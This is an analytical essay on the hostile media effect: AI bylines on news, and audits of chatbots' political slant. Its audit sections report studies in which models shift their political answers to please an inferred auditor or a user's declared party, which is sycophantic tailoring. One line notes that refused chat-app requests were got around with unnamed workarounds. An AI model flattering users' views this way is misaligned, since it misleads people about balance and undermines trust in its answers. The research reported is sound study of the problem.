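If involvement is the cause, the people who care most should see the most hostility, even in a text with no byline and no audience. But "involvement" covers several things. According to the Handbook chapter, Choi and colleagues found that South Korean students saw more hostility when an issue touched their values, but not when it only had consequences for them. Matthes found that emotional arousal predicted hostile perceptions even after he controlled for other kinds of involvement.

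A second explanation is social identity. Reid argued in 2012 that people judge the news as members of a group when that membership is on their minds. If he is right, reminding people of their party will make the news seem more hostile to them even if their opinions stay the same, and the same words will seem fairer from a member of their own group. Caring about an issue would not by itself produce either result. According to the Handbook chapter, Gunther, Miller and Liebhart measured group identification and extreme opinions separately in 2009 and found that strong identification went with less favourable views of the coverage and extreme opinions with more favourable ones. That is hard to explain if perceived hostility increases with the strength of a person's views. Reid's tests were also among those that favoured selective categorisation.

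Only the third explanation, fear of influence on others, predicts that ratings will change with audience size when the author and the reader's loyalties stay the same. It also predicts that the fear will disappear when there is nothing to be afraid of. Gunther and three colleagues found in 2012 that audience size stopped mattering when partisans read something slanted in their favour. Huge and Glynn found that hostile perceptions weakened during an election campaign as the race became less competitive. But social identity accounts for the difference between the Fox and CNN labels more easily than fear of influence does, because both networks reach national audiences.

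Eveland and Shah (2003) proposed the fourth in *The Impact of Individual and Interpersonal Factors on Perceived News Media Bias*. They argued that people form their idea of a fair report partly from conversation, so someone who talks about politics mainly with allies will come to regard the allies' view as normal and see balanced news as a departure from it. In the formula, conversation moves the neutral point, n. Two people with the same party, opinions and commitment should therefore see different amounts of bias if one talks mostly to allies and the other doesn't.

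Eveland and Shah tested this with a national survey from 2000. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "Most news media are biased against my views" from 1 to 6, and the average was 2.9, on the side of disagreement. Among the 1,131 people in the analysis, those who talked more often with strongly like-minded people agreed with it more, even after the researchers accounted for party, partisanship, political activity and overall amount of political talk. The relationship was modest (a standardised coefficient of .15, where 1 would be a perfect relationship with only two variables). It was strong among Republicans and almost absent among Democrats.

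The difference between the parties suggests that the content of the conversations also matters. Eveland and Shah thought that Republicans were passing on conservative leaders' accusations of liberal bias, which would change beliefs about the source, c, as well as n. But a survey can't show whether the conversations or the beliefs came first, because people who already think the media are hostile may prefer to talk to others who agree.

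Several of these explanations could apply to the same reader. The experiments with labels support the explanations based on social identity and fear of influence more directly than the other two, because researchers can assign a byline at random but can't easily control the conversations a reader has had over a decade.

### What if the partisan is right?

Readers who see bias in a text may be right. But when supporters of GM food see more hostility in a text presented as a newspaper article than in the same text presented as an essay, the text's slant can't explain the difference. Their ratings must depend partly on what they believe about the author or the audience.

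But the comparison doesn't show which rating is more accurate. Partisans may have been too suspicious of the newspaper version or too lenient toward the essay version. If the text contained a subtle slant, the suspicious readers could have been the ones who noticed it. Readers may also reasonably expect more from a newspaper than from a student, so they could fairly criticize a national news story for an omission they would forgive in an essay.

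Judging a report partly by its label can be rational. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz asked participants whether the report was accurate and whether it told the whole story, which nobody can fully judge from 600 characters. Suppose a conservative believes that CNN leaves out something important in four of every ten police stories, and Fox in one of every ten. Without any way to check this particular report, the conservative should be more suspicious of the CNN version, even though the words are the same. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether the belief about CNN is correct.

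Researchers have to examine real coverage to tell whether it is slanted. D'Alessio and Allen's meta-analysis of presidential election coverage, one of several studies reviewed by Eveland and Shah, found no significant bias in newspapers, a small liberal bias in television news and a small conservative one in news magazines. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who said election coverage had a liberal bias rose from 12 percent in January 1988 to 43 percent in November 1996. Watts and colleagues found that growing news coverage of the accusation explained the rise, while changes in how favourably the press covered the candidates did not. This makes it unlikely that most of the increase came from readers noticing a new slant. Individual stories could still be slanted, because slants in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

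Journalists sometimes treat complaints from both sides as a sign of fairness. Ron Seely, a reporter at the Wisconsin State Journal, heard from environmental groups and from people with a stake in the utilities after he wrote about mercury emissions. He told the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences that in a way he felt he had done his job if both sides complained. The earlier worked example shows why this is weak evidence. The Republican and the Democrat allege opposite slants whenever a story lies between their neutral points, so both could complain about a story at +1.5, which clearly slants right. The Democrat's complaint would probably be much stronger, though, because the Democrat perceives a lean of 3.5 points and the Republican only half a point.

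## Experiments that credit the text to an AI

In the experiments on genetically modified food, partisans found a text more hostile when they thought it was a newspaper story. If they reacted this way partly because they distrusted the journalist, they should react less strongly to a machine, which many people think of as having no politics. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (Huh, Kubin and von Sikorski, 2025) traces this idea to a 2001 study by Sundar and Nass, in which people rated news as more credible when they believed a machine, rather than a journalist, had selected it. Sundar later explained such results by the machine heuristic, readers' tendency to assume that a machine's text is objective without examining it closely.

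Under the formula, an AI byline can make an article seem less hostile without making it seem fair. Suppose the Republican and the Democrat from the minimum-wage example, whose neutral points are +2 and −2, read a balanced article (s = 0). Each suspects journalists of favouring the other party, so c is −1 for the Republican and +1 for the Democrat, and they perceive slants of −3 and +3. If they learn that a machine wrote the article and their suspicion vanishes, they perceive −2 and +2. Both still think the article leans against them, because the byline has not changed their ideas of what a fair article would contain.

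According to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people who learn that they are dealing with a machine also tend to see it as impersonal, cold and strategic, even when its words are indistinguishable from a person's. While an AI byline could make a text seem less hostile, it could also have the opposite effect, because readers have a reason to distrust an AI they think is being strategic.

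### From a headline to a full article

Cloudy, Banks and Bowman tested the calming effect in 2021 with a Facebook preview of a news story. The headline, "8 Key Findings from Newly Released Report on Abortion", took no side, so readers had little besides the byline to judge by. Readers who saw an AI byline were more likely to apply the machine heuristic, and people who applied it perceived less hostility. The same researchers found this pattern again in *Ai journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022), two experiments with 235 and 279 American adults on abortion and COVID-19 vaccine mandates. The strength of the pattern depended on how far the source's politics were from the reader's, but in different ways for the two issues.

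Statisticians call such a chain an indirect effect. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers could assign the byline at random but not people's belief in the objectivity of machines, and people who hold that belief may differ from others in many ways. An AI byline may also have a second indirect effect that works against the first. Huh and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Waddell found both. A byline shared by a journalist and a machine raised the news's credibility by making it seem less biased, but lowered it by making the author seem less human.

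Huh and colleagues tested whether the calming effect would hold for a full article in two pre-registered US experiments, with 408 people in September 2022 and 789 that November. Everyone read the same article on gun regulation, supposedly from USA Today, with three arguments in favour and three against. The byline named a journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both. Participants then answered two questions about the author's bias on a scale from 1 to 7, including whether they thought the author opposed gun regulations.

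Crediting the article to JAMIE alone reduced perceived hostility by 0.53 points in the first experiment (standard error 0.17) and 0.38 in the second (standard error 0.12), or about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations. With the joint byline, the changes were +0.07 and −0.14, neither reliably different from zero. The researchers suggest that readers may suspect the journalist of using only the AI material that suits the journalist's views.

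The questions were about the author's position, which may explain some of the difference between JAMIE and Charlie Miller. Someone can believe that a computer program has no opinion about guns and still think the article favours the other side. There was also not much perceived hostility to reduce, since the average scores of 3.61 and 2.64 were both below the midpoint of 4, meaning that participants tended to disagree that the author was against them.

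Part of the effect could also come from differences between the readers who remained in each group. As planned, the researchers excluded anyone who could not correctly identify the author, and about a fifth of those recruited dropped out of the sample. In the first experiment, this left 151 people in the AI group and 125 in the human one. If the groups started out equal, the human group lost more people, and those who stayed may have been unusually careful readers.

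### The part played by attitudes to AI

Huh and colleagues expected JAMIE to have the greatest effect on people who already liked AI but report the opposite. The table shows how much each byline changed perceived hostility compared with the human byline.

| Prior attitude to AI, as reported | JAMIE alone, September | JAMIE alone, November | Joint byline, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −0.80 | −0.71 | +0.13 |
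| Moderate | −0.49 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Positive | −0.25 | +0.01 | −0.46 |

The researchers' explanation is that people with a low opinion of AI were pleasantly surprised to see it produce a professional article, while enthusiasts had expected one. That is possible, but the attitude scores may instead have been read backwards. The paper describes a scale from 1 (agree) to 7 (disagree), with items such as the statement that AI will benefit humankind, and does not mention reversing the scores. If nobody reversed them, the high scorers were the people who disliked AI, and the labels in the first column are swapped. JAMIE would then have calmed people who liked AI, as the researchers had predicted. The joint byline would have calmed people who disliked AI, perhaps because they were glad that a human was involved.

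However, the mistake may be only in the printed description. The paper describes the scale for commenting on the article, sharing it and posting it in the same way, with 1 meaning strong agreement, and the average answers were all between 2.7 and 3.4. If that description is right, people were generally willing to post an article about gun laws on their own social media, which is hard to believe. The data are public, so someone could check how the researchers scored the answers. Until then, we can say that the effect of JAMIE's byline varied with people's attitudes to AI, but we can't be confident about the direction.

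The same uncertainty affects a smaller finding from the second experiment, that people who perceived less hostility were more willing to share the article with friends and family. Even if Huh and colleagues are right about the direction, multiplying the two estimates (−0.38 × −0.15) gives an increase in willingness to share of only about 0.06 points on a seven-point scale.

### Headlines for and against Trump

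An AI byline may help a text less when the text openly takes sides. Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, had 511 Americans read 15 headlines about Donald Trump, five against him, five neutral and five in his favour. They had a language model rewrite real headlines with a different slant, then kept only the sets that 90 people in a pilot study had rated as intended. In one set, Trump either "denies asking" the former FBI director to drop an investigation or "never asked" him. Each participant saw all 15 headlines under the same byline, which named a staff reporter, an "automated journalism algorithm" or both.

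The table gives the average rating by Trump's opponents, then the average by his supporters, with the gap between them in brackets. The scale runs from −5 (strongly biased against Trump) to +5 (strongly biased in his favour).

| Headlines | Algorithm | Algorithm and reporter | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Trump | −1.95 / −3.02 (1.07) | −2.13 / −3.25 (1.12) | −1.98 / −2.91 (0.93) |
| Neutral | +0.51 / −0.37 (0.88) | +0.30 / −0.55 (0.85) | +0.38 / −0.10 (0.48) |
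| For Trump | +1.51 / +0.73 (0.78) | +1.38 / +0.76 (0.62) | +1.40 / +1.22 (0.18) |

Crediting the algorithm did not narrow the gap between the two sides. The gap was smallest when the byline named only the reporter, but the differences between bylines were not statistically significant for either kind of slanted headline. The abstract reports that the byline affected the gap for anti-Trump headlines. That effect appeared only after Jia and Liu adjusted for people's prior belief in the machine heuristic, and even then it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

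The results for neutral headlines are harder to reconcile with the idea that machines seem impartial. When the byline named only the algorithm, Trump's opponents thought these headlines favoured him and his supporters thought they were biased against him. Both averages are more than two standard errors from zero. The strong form of the hostile media effect therefore appeared even when readers had no human author to suspect.

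The slant of the headlines affected ratings much more than the byline did. Each side's average rating was between 3.4 and 4.1 points higher for the pro-Trump headlines than for the anti-Trump ones, while changing the byline never moved it by more than half a point. Trump's supporters and opponents also recognised when headlines favoured their own side, so they did not see every headline as hostile.

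Jia and Liu had expected the algorithm to calm people for a reason other than the machine heuristic. A less credible author, like the student essayist in the experiments on genetically modified food, might seem less threatening. Participants did rate algorithms as less credible than human authors (3.75 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale), but this did not reduce the gap either.

The two teams' results are easier to reconcile if an AI byline mainly changes what people think of the author, because the gun study asked about the author, while the ratings in the table describe the headlines. The article credited to JAMIE also gave an equal number of arguments for each side, which a headline has no room to do. Some of the rewritten headlines were garbled, such as "Trump Said That Shouldn't Matter Those State of The Union Ratings", so readers may not have treated them as ordinary news.

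### Less biased but less trusted

People do not necessarily trust an AI writer more when they think it is less biased. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) compared reactions to human journalists and news bots. People trusted the human journalists more and had more positive attitudes towards them, but saw the news bots as less biased. Trust also depends on whether an author is competent and will answer for mistakes, so a reader may think that a news bot has no reason to favour either party and still doubt its accuracy.

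When people can choose what to read, an AI byline can't calm those who avoid the article because it is credited to AI. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment with 2,011 Americans, which varied several features of each news option at random to see how much each one mattered. Participants trusted news credited to AI as little as news from the other side's outlets, and were as unwilling to read it. This held whatever their attitudes to AI. The gun experiments would lead us to expect otherwise, although this experiment measured trust and willingness to read rather than hostility.

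Other experiments suggest that an AI label slightly lowers people's opinion of a text without changing much else. Graefe and Bohlken's meta-analysis of 12 studies, which Jia and Liu cite, found that readers rated human and automated news as equally credible when they compared the texts themselves, but rated news as slightly less credible when it was credited to an algorithm. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested labels on a random sample of British adults and found that they reduced perceived accuracy but had limited effects beyond that. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), the labels changed who people thought had written a policy message. But messages labeled as AI-written raised support for the policy only about one point less than those labeled as human-written, a difference that could easily be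 due to chance (p = 0.27).

### When the AI has a side

Participants in the gun experiments had no reason to think JAMIE leaned left or right. Both experiments also began before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so few people can have had firm views about the politics of AI writers. Today's chatbots come from well-known companies, and users may have opinions about those companies and their home countries.

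*Their AI Versus Our AI* (*Science Communication*, 2026) examines whether there is a "hostile AI perception" in China, a version of the hostile media effect for chatbots. The experiment uses corrections of climate misinformation with a geopolitical framing, such as (to invent an example) the claim that foreign powers made up global warming to hold back China's economy. The correction comes from a domestic or a foreign AI, with or without supporting evidence, and a fifth group serves as a control.

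This design can separate beliefs about machines from beliefs about sides, because both sources are machines. People who apply the machine heuristic to any AI should find the domestic and foreign corrections equally fair, while people who think in terms of "our AI" and "their AI" should see more bias in the foreign one. Adding evidence helps to distinguish two kinds of suspicion, because it may persuade people who doubt a foreign chatbot's facts but probably won't persuade those who resent any foreign correction. Suspicion of a foreign chatbot is not necessarily prejudice, though, since a model built abroad may well reflect foreign assumptions.

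American partisans could divide over a chatbot in a similar way. Suppose the two readers of the balanced article believe that its AI author leans left, so that c is −1 for both. The Republican then perceives −3 and the Democrat +1. They perceived −3 and +3 when they thought a journalist had written it, so the AI byline reduces perceived bias only for the Democrat.

The AI that neither reader suspects gave −2 and +2. The left-leaning AI makes the article seem one point more hostile to the Republican and one point less hostile to the Democrat, so average hostility is 2 in both cases. The main analysis by Huh and colleagues combined supporters and opponents of gun regulation, so it could miss the effect of a byline that made the article seem less hostile to one side and more hostile to the other. To find out whether people react badly to an AI they think is against them, researchers have to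 give them that belief, as *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* did with warnings about ChatGPT.

### Bylines and conversations

An AI byline seems most likely to calm people who would have suspected a human author and don't know of any political lean in the AI. It is more likely to provoke people who associate the AI with the other side. The first case can arise when a newspaper starts using an unfamiliar program, but it hardly applies to a famous chatbot, because users already know that a machine is answering and have no journalist to compare it with.

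Most of these experiments also used news articles or headlines, and people may react differently in a conversation. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports one experiment based on an article, with 862 people, and one based on interaction, with 868. In the article, machine-like wording increased trust in AI. In the interactive version, human-like cues helped instead, by giving people a sense of social presence and personal connection. The effects were modest, and the subject was science communication rather than party politics, but the results suggest that a cue that works in a byline may not work in a chat.

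What the AI writes may matter more than the label. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that using language models to reword slanted news could make readers on the other side more receptive, although the models' estimates of the effect were too high. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints* quotes a researcher whose team found that a chatbot offering several perspectives seemed balanced to people "across the board", including those who distrust mainstream media. The same researcher warned that presenting mainstream and alternative views of climate change side by side, as their chatbot had done, could make fringe claims seem as well supported as the scientific consensus.

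## Audits of chatbots' political slant, and why the score depends on who asks

Researchers estimate a chatbot's political slant by asking it questions and scoring the replies. Nobody writes those replies in advance, so researchers can't balance them beforehand and check them with neutral readers, as they can when they write a news article about gun laws. Most of these audits place chatbots on the left. We need to know how auditors score answers before we use that result to judge whether a complaint of bias is fair.

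### Three ways to score a chatbot

The simplest audits give the model a political questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used several, including the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements. They scored strong agreement as +2, agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and strong disagreement as −2, then reversed the sign for left-wing statements so that a positive score always indicates a right-wing answer. For example, a model that strongly disagrees with "The rich are too highly taxed" scores −2. The model's overall score is the average of its scores on the statements.

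That average depends partly on the choice of statements. Törnberg and Schimmel classed 36 of them as right-wing, 20 as left-wing and six as neither. A model that agreed with every statement would score (36 − 20) / 62 = +0.26, slightly to the right, even if it had no political views. Some models do answer mechanically. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had to drop one model from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, a version not yet trained as a chatbot, because it always chose whichever of "support" and "oppose" came first.

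The imbalance in the Political Compass Test pushes scores to the right, so it can't explain why chatbots score on the left. The multiple-choice format might explain it, because it leaves no room for a balanced answer. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a model that answered 84 open-ended prompts with several perspectives, and suggests that the left lean in earlier audits may come from forcing models to choose. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger models tended towards the libertarian left on the Political Compass Test, but cautions that this does not prove that every model has a stable ideology.

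A second procedure compares a model's answers with those of party supporters in opinion surveys. Suppose a survey asks whether the government regulates business too little, about the right amount or too much, and Democrats split 70, 20 and 10 percent across those answers, while Republicans split 15, 25 and 60 percent. The model answers "too little". To match it, Democrats would have to move an average of 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 steps along the scale, and Republicans 0.25 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.45 steps. Dividing by the maximum of two steps gives distances of 0.20 and 0.73, so the item counts as closer to Democrats. Statisticians call this measure the Wasserstein distance.

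If the model had answered "about the right amount", the distances would have been 0.40 from Democrats and 0.38 from Republicans. An auditor who reports only the share of items closer to each party would count this near tie as a full item for the Republicans.

The choice of comparison group matters even more. Aldahoul and colleagues had 43 models vote on bills from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 survey questions. On the main dimension separating the parties, the models looked moderate compared with members of Congress, but every model was on the Democratic side compared with voters, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat. These overall positions also hide large differences between issues. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. The researchers avoid the term "political bias" because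 it implies a departure from neutrality, which nobody has defined well.

The third procedure analyses what models write when people make ordinary requests. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) turned real users' requests into 3,916 templates, such as a request for a poem or a blog post, and combined them with 212 political issues. A separate model graded each text on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con". For 20 of the issues, the researchers subtracted the share of texts against from the share in favour, and did the same with Democrats' and Republicans' votes on a political website.

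On legalising same-sex marriage, 94 percent of Democrats were in favour and 6 percent against, which gives a score of +0.88, though the paper also gives +0.96. Republicans scored −0.24, and the largest models scored between +0.91 and +0.95. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20 issues. But the models date from 2024, and the voters were volunteers rather than a representative sample.

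This scale can also make a balanced model look partisan. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score zero on every issue. On same-sex marriage, zero is 0.88 from the Democrats' score and 0.24 from the Republicans', so the model would count as closer to Republicans. The comparison measures which party a model resembles, not whether its texts are fair.

Auditors can instead check directly whether an answer gives both sides, as Schaul did by hand. Asked about *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court decision that loosened limits on corporate election spending, OpenAI's model called for it to be overturned, while Google's and Anthropic's models presented opposing views. The 30-word limit may have made it harder to give both sides. Anthropic objected that its chatbot, Claude, usually has more room for context.

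### When a conservative asks the questions

All these procedures assume that a model gives everyone much the same answers. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 with six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a 25-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys, and the Political Compass Test. All six models leaned left on all three when given no information about the asker.

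The researchers then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, adding a sentence about the asker, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Altogether they collected 30,990 responses. In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear.

| Asker | Items closer to Democrats than Republicans (range across six models) | Model says the asker wants the Democratic answer (average) |
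|---|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, every model's answers came out closer to Republicans' on most of the 500 questions. Five of the six models also moved to the right of centre on the Political Compass Test, while GPT-4o stayed left of centre, moving from −1.12 to −0.50. On average, claiming to be conservative brought the answers 0.081 closer to Republicans, while claiming to be progressive brought them only 0.010 closer to Democrats.

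Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models infer from the questions who is auditing them and adjust their answers to suit that person. When asked to describe the person behind the questionnaire, models mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure 94 percent of the time, and they usually described this person as wanting the Democratic answer. If a model already assumes a left-leaning audience, being told that the asker is a progressive Democrat should change its answers little. On this view, the usual left-wing score is partly a result of sycophancy towards the auditor.

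The asymmetry could also be a ceiling effect, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. Using the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the progressive sentence raised the Democratic share from about 74 to 89 percent, and the conservative sentence lowered it from 74 to about 29 percent. Each shift covered roughly three fifths of the available room. The distance measure also has a limit, because a single answer can't match a group whose members disagree. In the invented survey item, even the most Democratic answer was 0.20 away from Democrats. Much of the eight-to-one ratio therefore comes from where the models started.

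Törnberg and Schimmel recognise the ceiling but argue that the models are still adjusting their answers to suit the asker. They note that the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative (r = 0.80), whereas a model with a firm left-wing ideology should have resisted. This is weak evidence. With only six models, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.98. The same correlation would appear if the conservative sentence brought every model to roughly the same position, since those that started further left would have further to go. A model might do that by taking the sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. The researchers accept that this almost certainly explains some of the movement.

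Two of the paper's own checks also fit less well with the idea that the models inferred a researcher was asking and leaned left to please them. The models placed the undescribed asker at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. Their answers barely changed when the asker claimed to be a retiree, a student or an ordinary American. On the 30 most divisive questions, claiming to be a retiree moved the answers about 0.03 away from Democrats, compared with 0.47 for claiming to be a conservative Republican. If the models had been leaning left to please a researcher, their answers should have changed more when the asker claimed to be a retiree.

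It therefore seems well established that models adapt to a declared party, but it is much less certain that their default lean comes from guesses about the auditor. Training may explain more of the lean. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after they were trained as chatbots, and found that all three moved left, ending near the average strong Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel themselves regard the default lean as real and don't claim that a neutral prompt would remove it.

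### Subtler signs of a user's politics

Few people state their party before asking a question, but their wording may reveal it. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 percent for the three closed models.

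The researchers also gave nine of the models short biographies of the user, and got enough usable answers from eight. The user's stated ideology affected the answers far more than race, gender, age or education did. The gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives ranged from 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6.

These results also cast doubt on the idea that models always move more easily to the right. Loaded terms and assumptions moved answers 0.74 points towards the side that liberal biographies favoured, but only 0.23 points towards the other side. Products also differ. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports an experiment with 7,500 simulated conversations in which users revealed their politics through small talk. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

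Users may not notice when a chatbot adjusts to their politics, because an answer can lean towards their group while still appearing to cover both sides. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models either a description of the user's political group or an opinion from an otherwise anonymous user. The description alone shifted every model's answers. Yet AI judges found that only 20 percent of these answers left out one side's facts or arguments, compared with 28 percent after a stated opinion and 9 percent with neither.

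### ChatGPT's memory before the 2026 midterms

Most of these audits tested the models through an API, the connection software developers use, rather than through the apps most people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of harmful and helpful behaviour rather than politics, found that GPT-4o behaved very differently through the API than in the app.

In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models through their APIs to name one candidate in each of 479 US election contests (林, 2026, *AI也有政黨傾向？*). When they picked a major-party candidate, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92 percent of the time. Both companies' chat apps refused the same request. OpenAI objected that the API does not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT (Сизов, 2026, *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*), though Convovo's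 leader later got the apps to answer with simple workarounds.

A team at Princeton avoided this problem by auditing people's own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last four days before the midterms. A browser extension sent each question four times from the user's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers needed the repeats to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

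Memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party on average (p < 0.05). By the project's conversion, that is a little under 0.1 points on the judges' scale, so memory would put a typical Democrat's answer and a typical Republican's less than 0.2 points further apart. Only two of 576 answers about how to vote made an outright recommendation, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

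Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it. For an Ohio Republican concerned about drug prices, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it. Memory moved that answer towards both the user's party and the middle of the scale.

The project's researchers say these results are preliminary and may change. AI judges may rate slant differently from human readers, and an answer that mentioned a user's circumstances could have hinted that it used memory. The experiment may also understate how much answers differ in practice, because everyone sent questions written by the researchers, while real partisans use their own words. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location.

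### Comparing impressions of different answers

Chatbots' default lean to the left appears in questionnaires, survey comparisons and realistic writing tasks. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play over several turns, found that seven of eight models leaned left. A Republican who complains that a chatbot leans left may well be describing its answers accurately. But the score changes with the procedure, the comparison group and the person asking, so no single number can serve as the true slant, s, for judging a reader's perception wrong.

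Auditors can avoid choosing a political midpoint by testing whether a model treats opposite requests alike. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies a method from Anthropic in which a judge compares a model's responses to matching requests to argue each side of an issue. A model that hedges more on one side is not even-handed. The results still change with the language of the prompt. The method also assumes that fairness means equal treatment, which a reader who thinks the evidence strongly favours one side will not accept.

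If answers vary with the user, the illustrative formula needs a separate s for each reader. The Republican's neutral point is +2 and the Democrat's is −2. If the chatbot moves a balanced answer one point towards each of them, the Republican receives an answer at +1 and perceives −1, while the Democrat receives one at −1 and perceives +1. Their perceptions differ by 2 points, compared with 4 if they read the same text. If the chatbot moves the answer two points towards each, both perceive zero and neither complains, although their answers are 4 points apart.

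A fall in complaints could therefore mean that a chatbot has become fairer or better at matching its users' views. The average effect of memory in the Princeton audit is far too small to prevent many complaints, but stating a party or asking a loaded question can change the answers much more. Two partisans who disagree about whether ChatGPT is biased may also have read different answers, just as the voters telephoned in 1980 may have seen different coverage.

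## Ten thousand Americans judge the slant of 24 models

Partisans who disagree about a chatbot read different answers, and they usually know which company made it. In 2025 three political scientists, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, avoided both problems by showing Democrats and Republicans answers from the same pool, with the models' names removed. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) introduces the website where they published the results. In all, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, 18 each, of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics.

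Hall told Harrison that the political quizzes in other audits don't resemble how people really use chatbots. His team instead asked each model direct questions, and added some that respondents said they would ask. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, gives two examples: whether the United States should enact additional tariffs on foreign goods, and whether the federal minimum wage should be "significantly increased or remain at its current level".

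### From one comparison to a score

Each respondent compared two anonymous answers to the same question. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that the researchers asked which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then in which direction. They scored each model by averaging these judgements, as Hall describes in his essay *AI's Political Architecture*.

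Suppose a respondent reads two answers about the death penalty, one arguing for abolition and the other setting out both sides, and calls the first biased towards Democrats and the second unbiased. The simplest coding would give the first answer −1 and the second 0, while an answer judged biased towards Republicans would get +1. If 100 people judged answers from the model that wrote the first one, and 35 saw a Democratic slant, 18 a Republican slant and 47 none, the model's score would be (18 − 35) / 100 = −0.17.

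OpenAI's o3 did score −0.17, but the split in this example is invented. On the same coding, the score would also be −0.17 if 17 people saw a Democratic slant and 83 saw none. Because the score nets opposing complaints against each other, two models with the same score could annoy very different numbers of people.

The researchers also counted the topics on which readers saw a slant, and that count depends on how many people judged each answer. If the evaluations were spread evenly, each model received about 250 on each topic. With judgements split as in the example, the standard error would be about 0.045, so a topic's average would have to be roughly 0.09 from zero for the study to detect a slant reliably. A topic with "no slant" may have a smaller lean.

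Because people judged the answers in pairs, the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the zero point. Someone who reads a mildly left-leaning answer beside a strongly left-leaning one may call only the second biased. This shouldn't favour any model if the pairs are random, because each model is compared with much the same others. But if most of the 24 models lean left, a mildly left-leaning model could be rated neutral.

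### OpenAI, Google and xAI

According to Fox Business, readers saw o3's answers as leaning Democratic on 27 of the 30 topics and as unslanted on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average slant rating of −0.02. Readers saw no slant in its answers on 21 topics, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three.

When the researchers combined each company's models, OpenAI had the largest perceived slant, about four times Google's. That ratio is imprecise because Google's average was statistically indistinguishable from neutral, or zero. If OpenAI's average were −0.16 and Google's −0.04, an error of 0.02 either way in Google's figure could make the true ratio as low as 2.7 or as high as 8. It is safer to say that readers saw a clear lean to the left in OpenAI's models and little or none in Google's.

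Respondents from both parties saw the second-largest slant to the left in models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. Musk has often attacked "woke" AI, so readers who knew they were judging his chatbot, Grok, might have expected its answers to be conservative and judged them that way. The blind ratings removed that source cue, and with it much of c in the illustrative formula. Respondents could still be influenced by their general beliefs about AI. A widespread belief that chatbots lean left might shift every score to the left, but it can't explain why readers saw so much more slant in one anonymous model than in another.

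### What Democrats should have seen

Republicans rated nearly all the models as left-leaning. This is weak evidence about the hostile media effect, because Republicans would report a left slant whether it was real or imagined. The Democrats' ratings are more useful, since three accounts of perceived bias make different predictions about them.

| Account | Republicans should see | Democrats should see |
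|---|---|---|
| Strong hostile media effect | A lean to the left | A lean to the right |
| Relative hostile media effect | A lean to the left | A smaller lean to the left |
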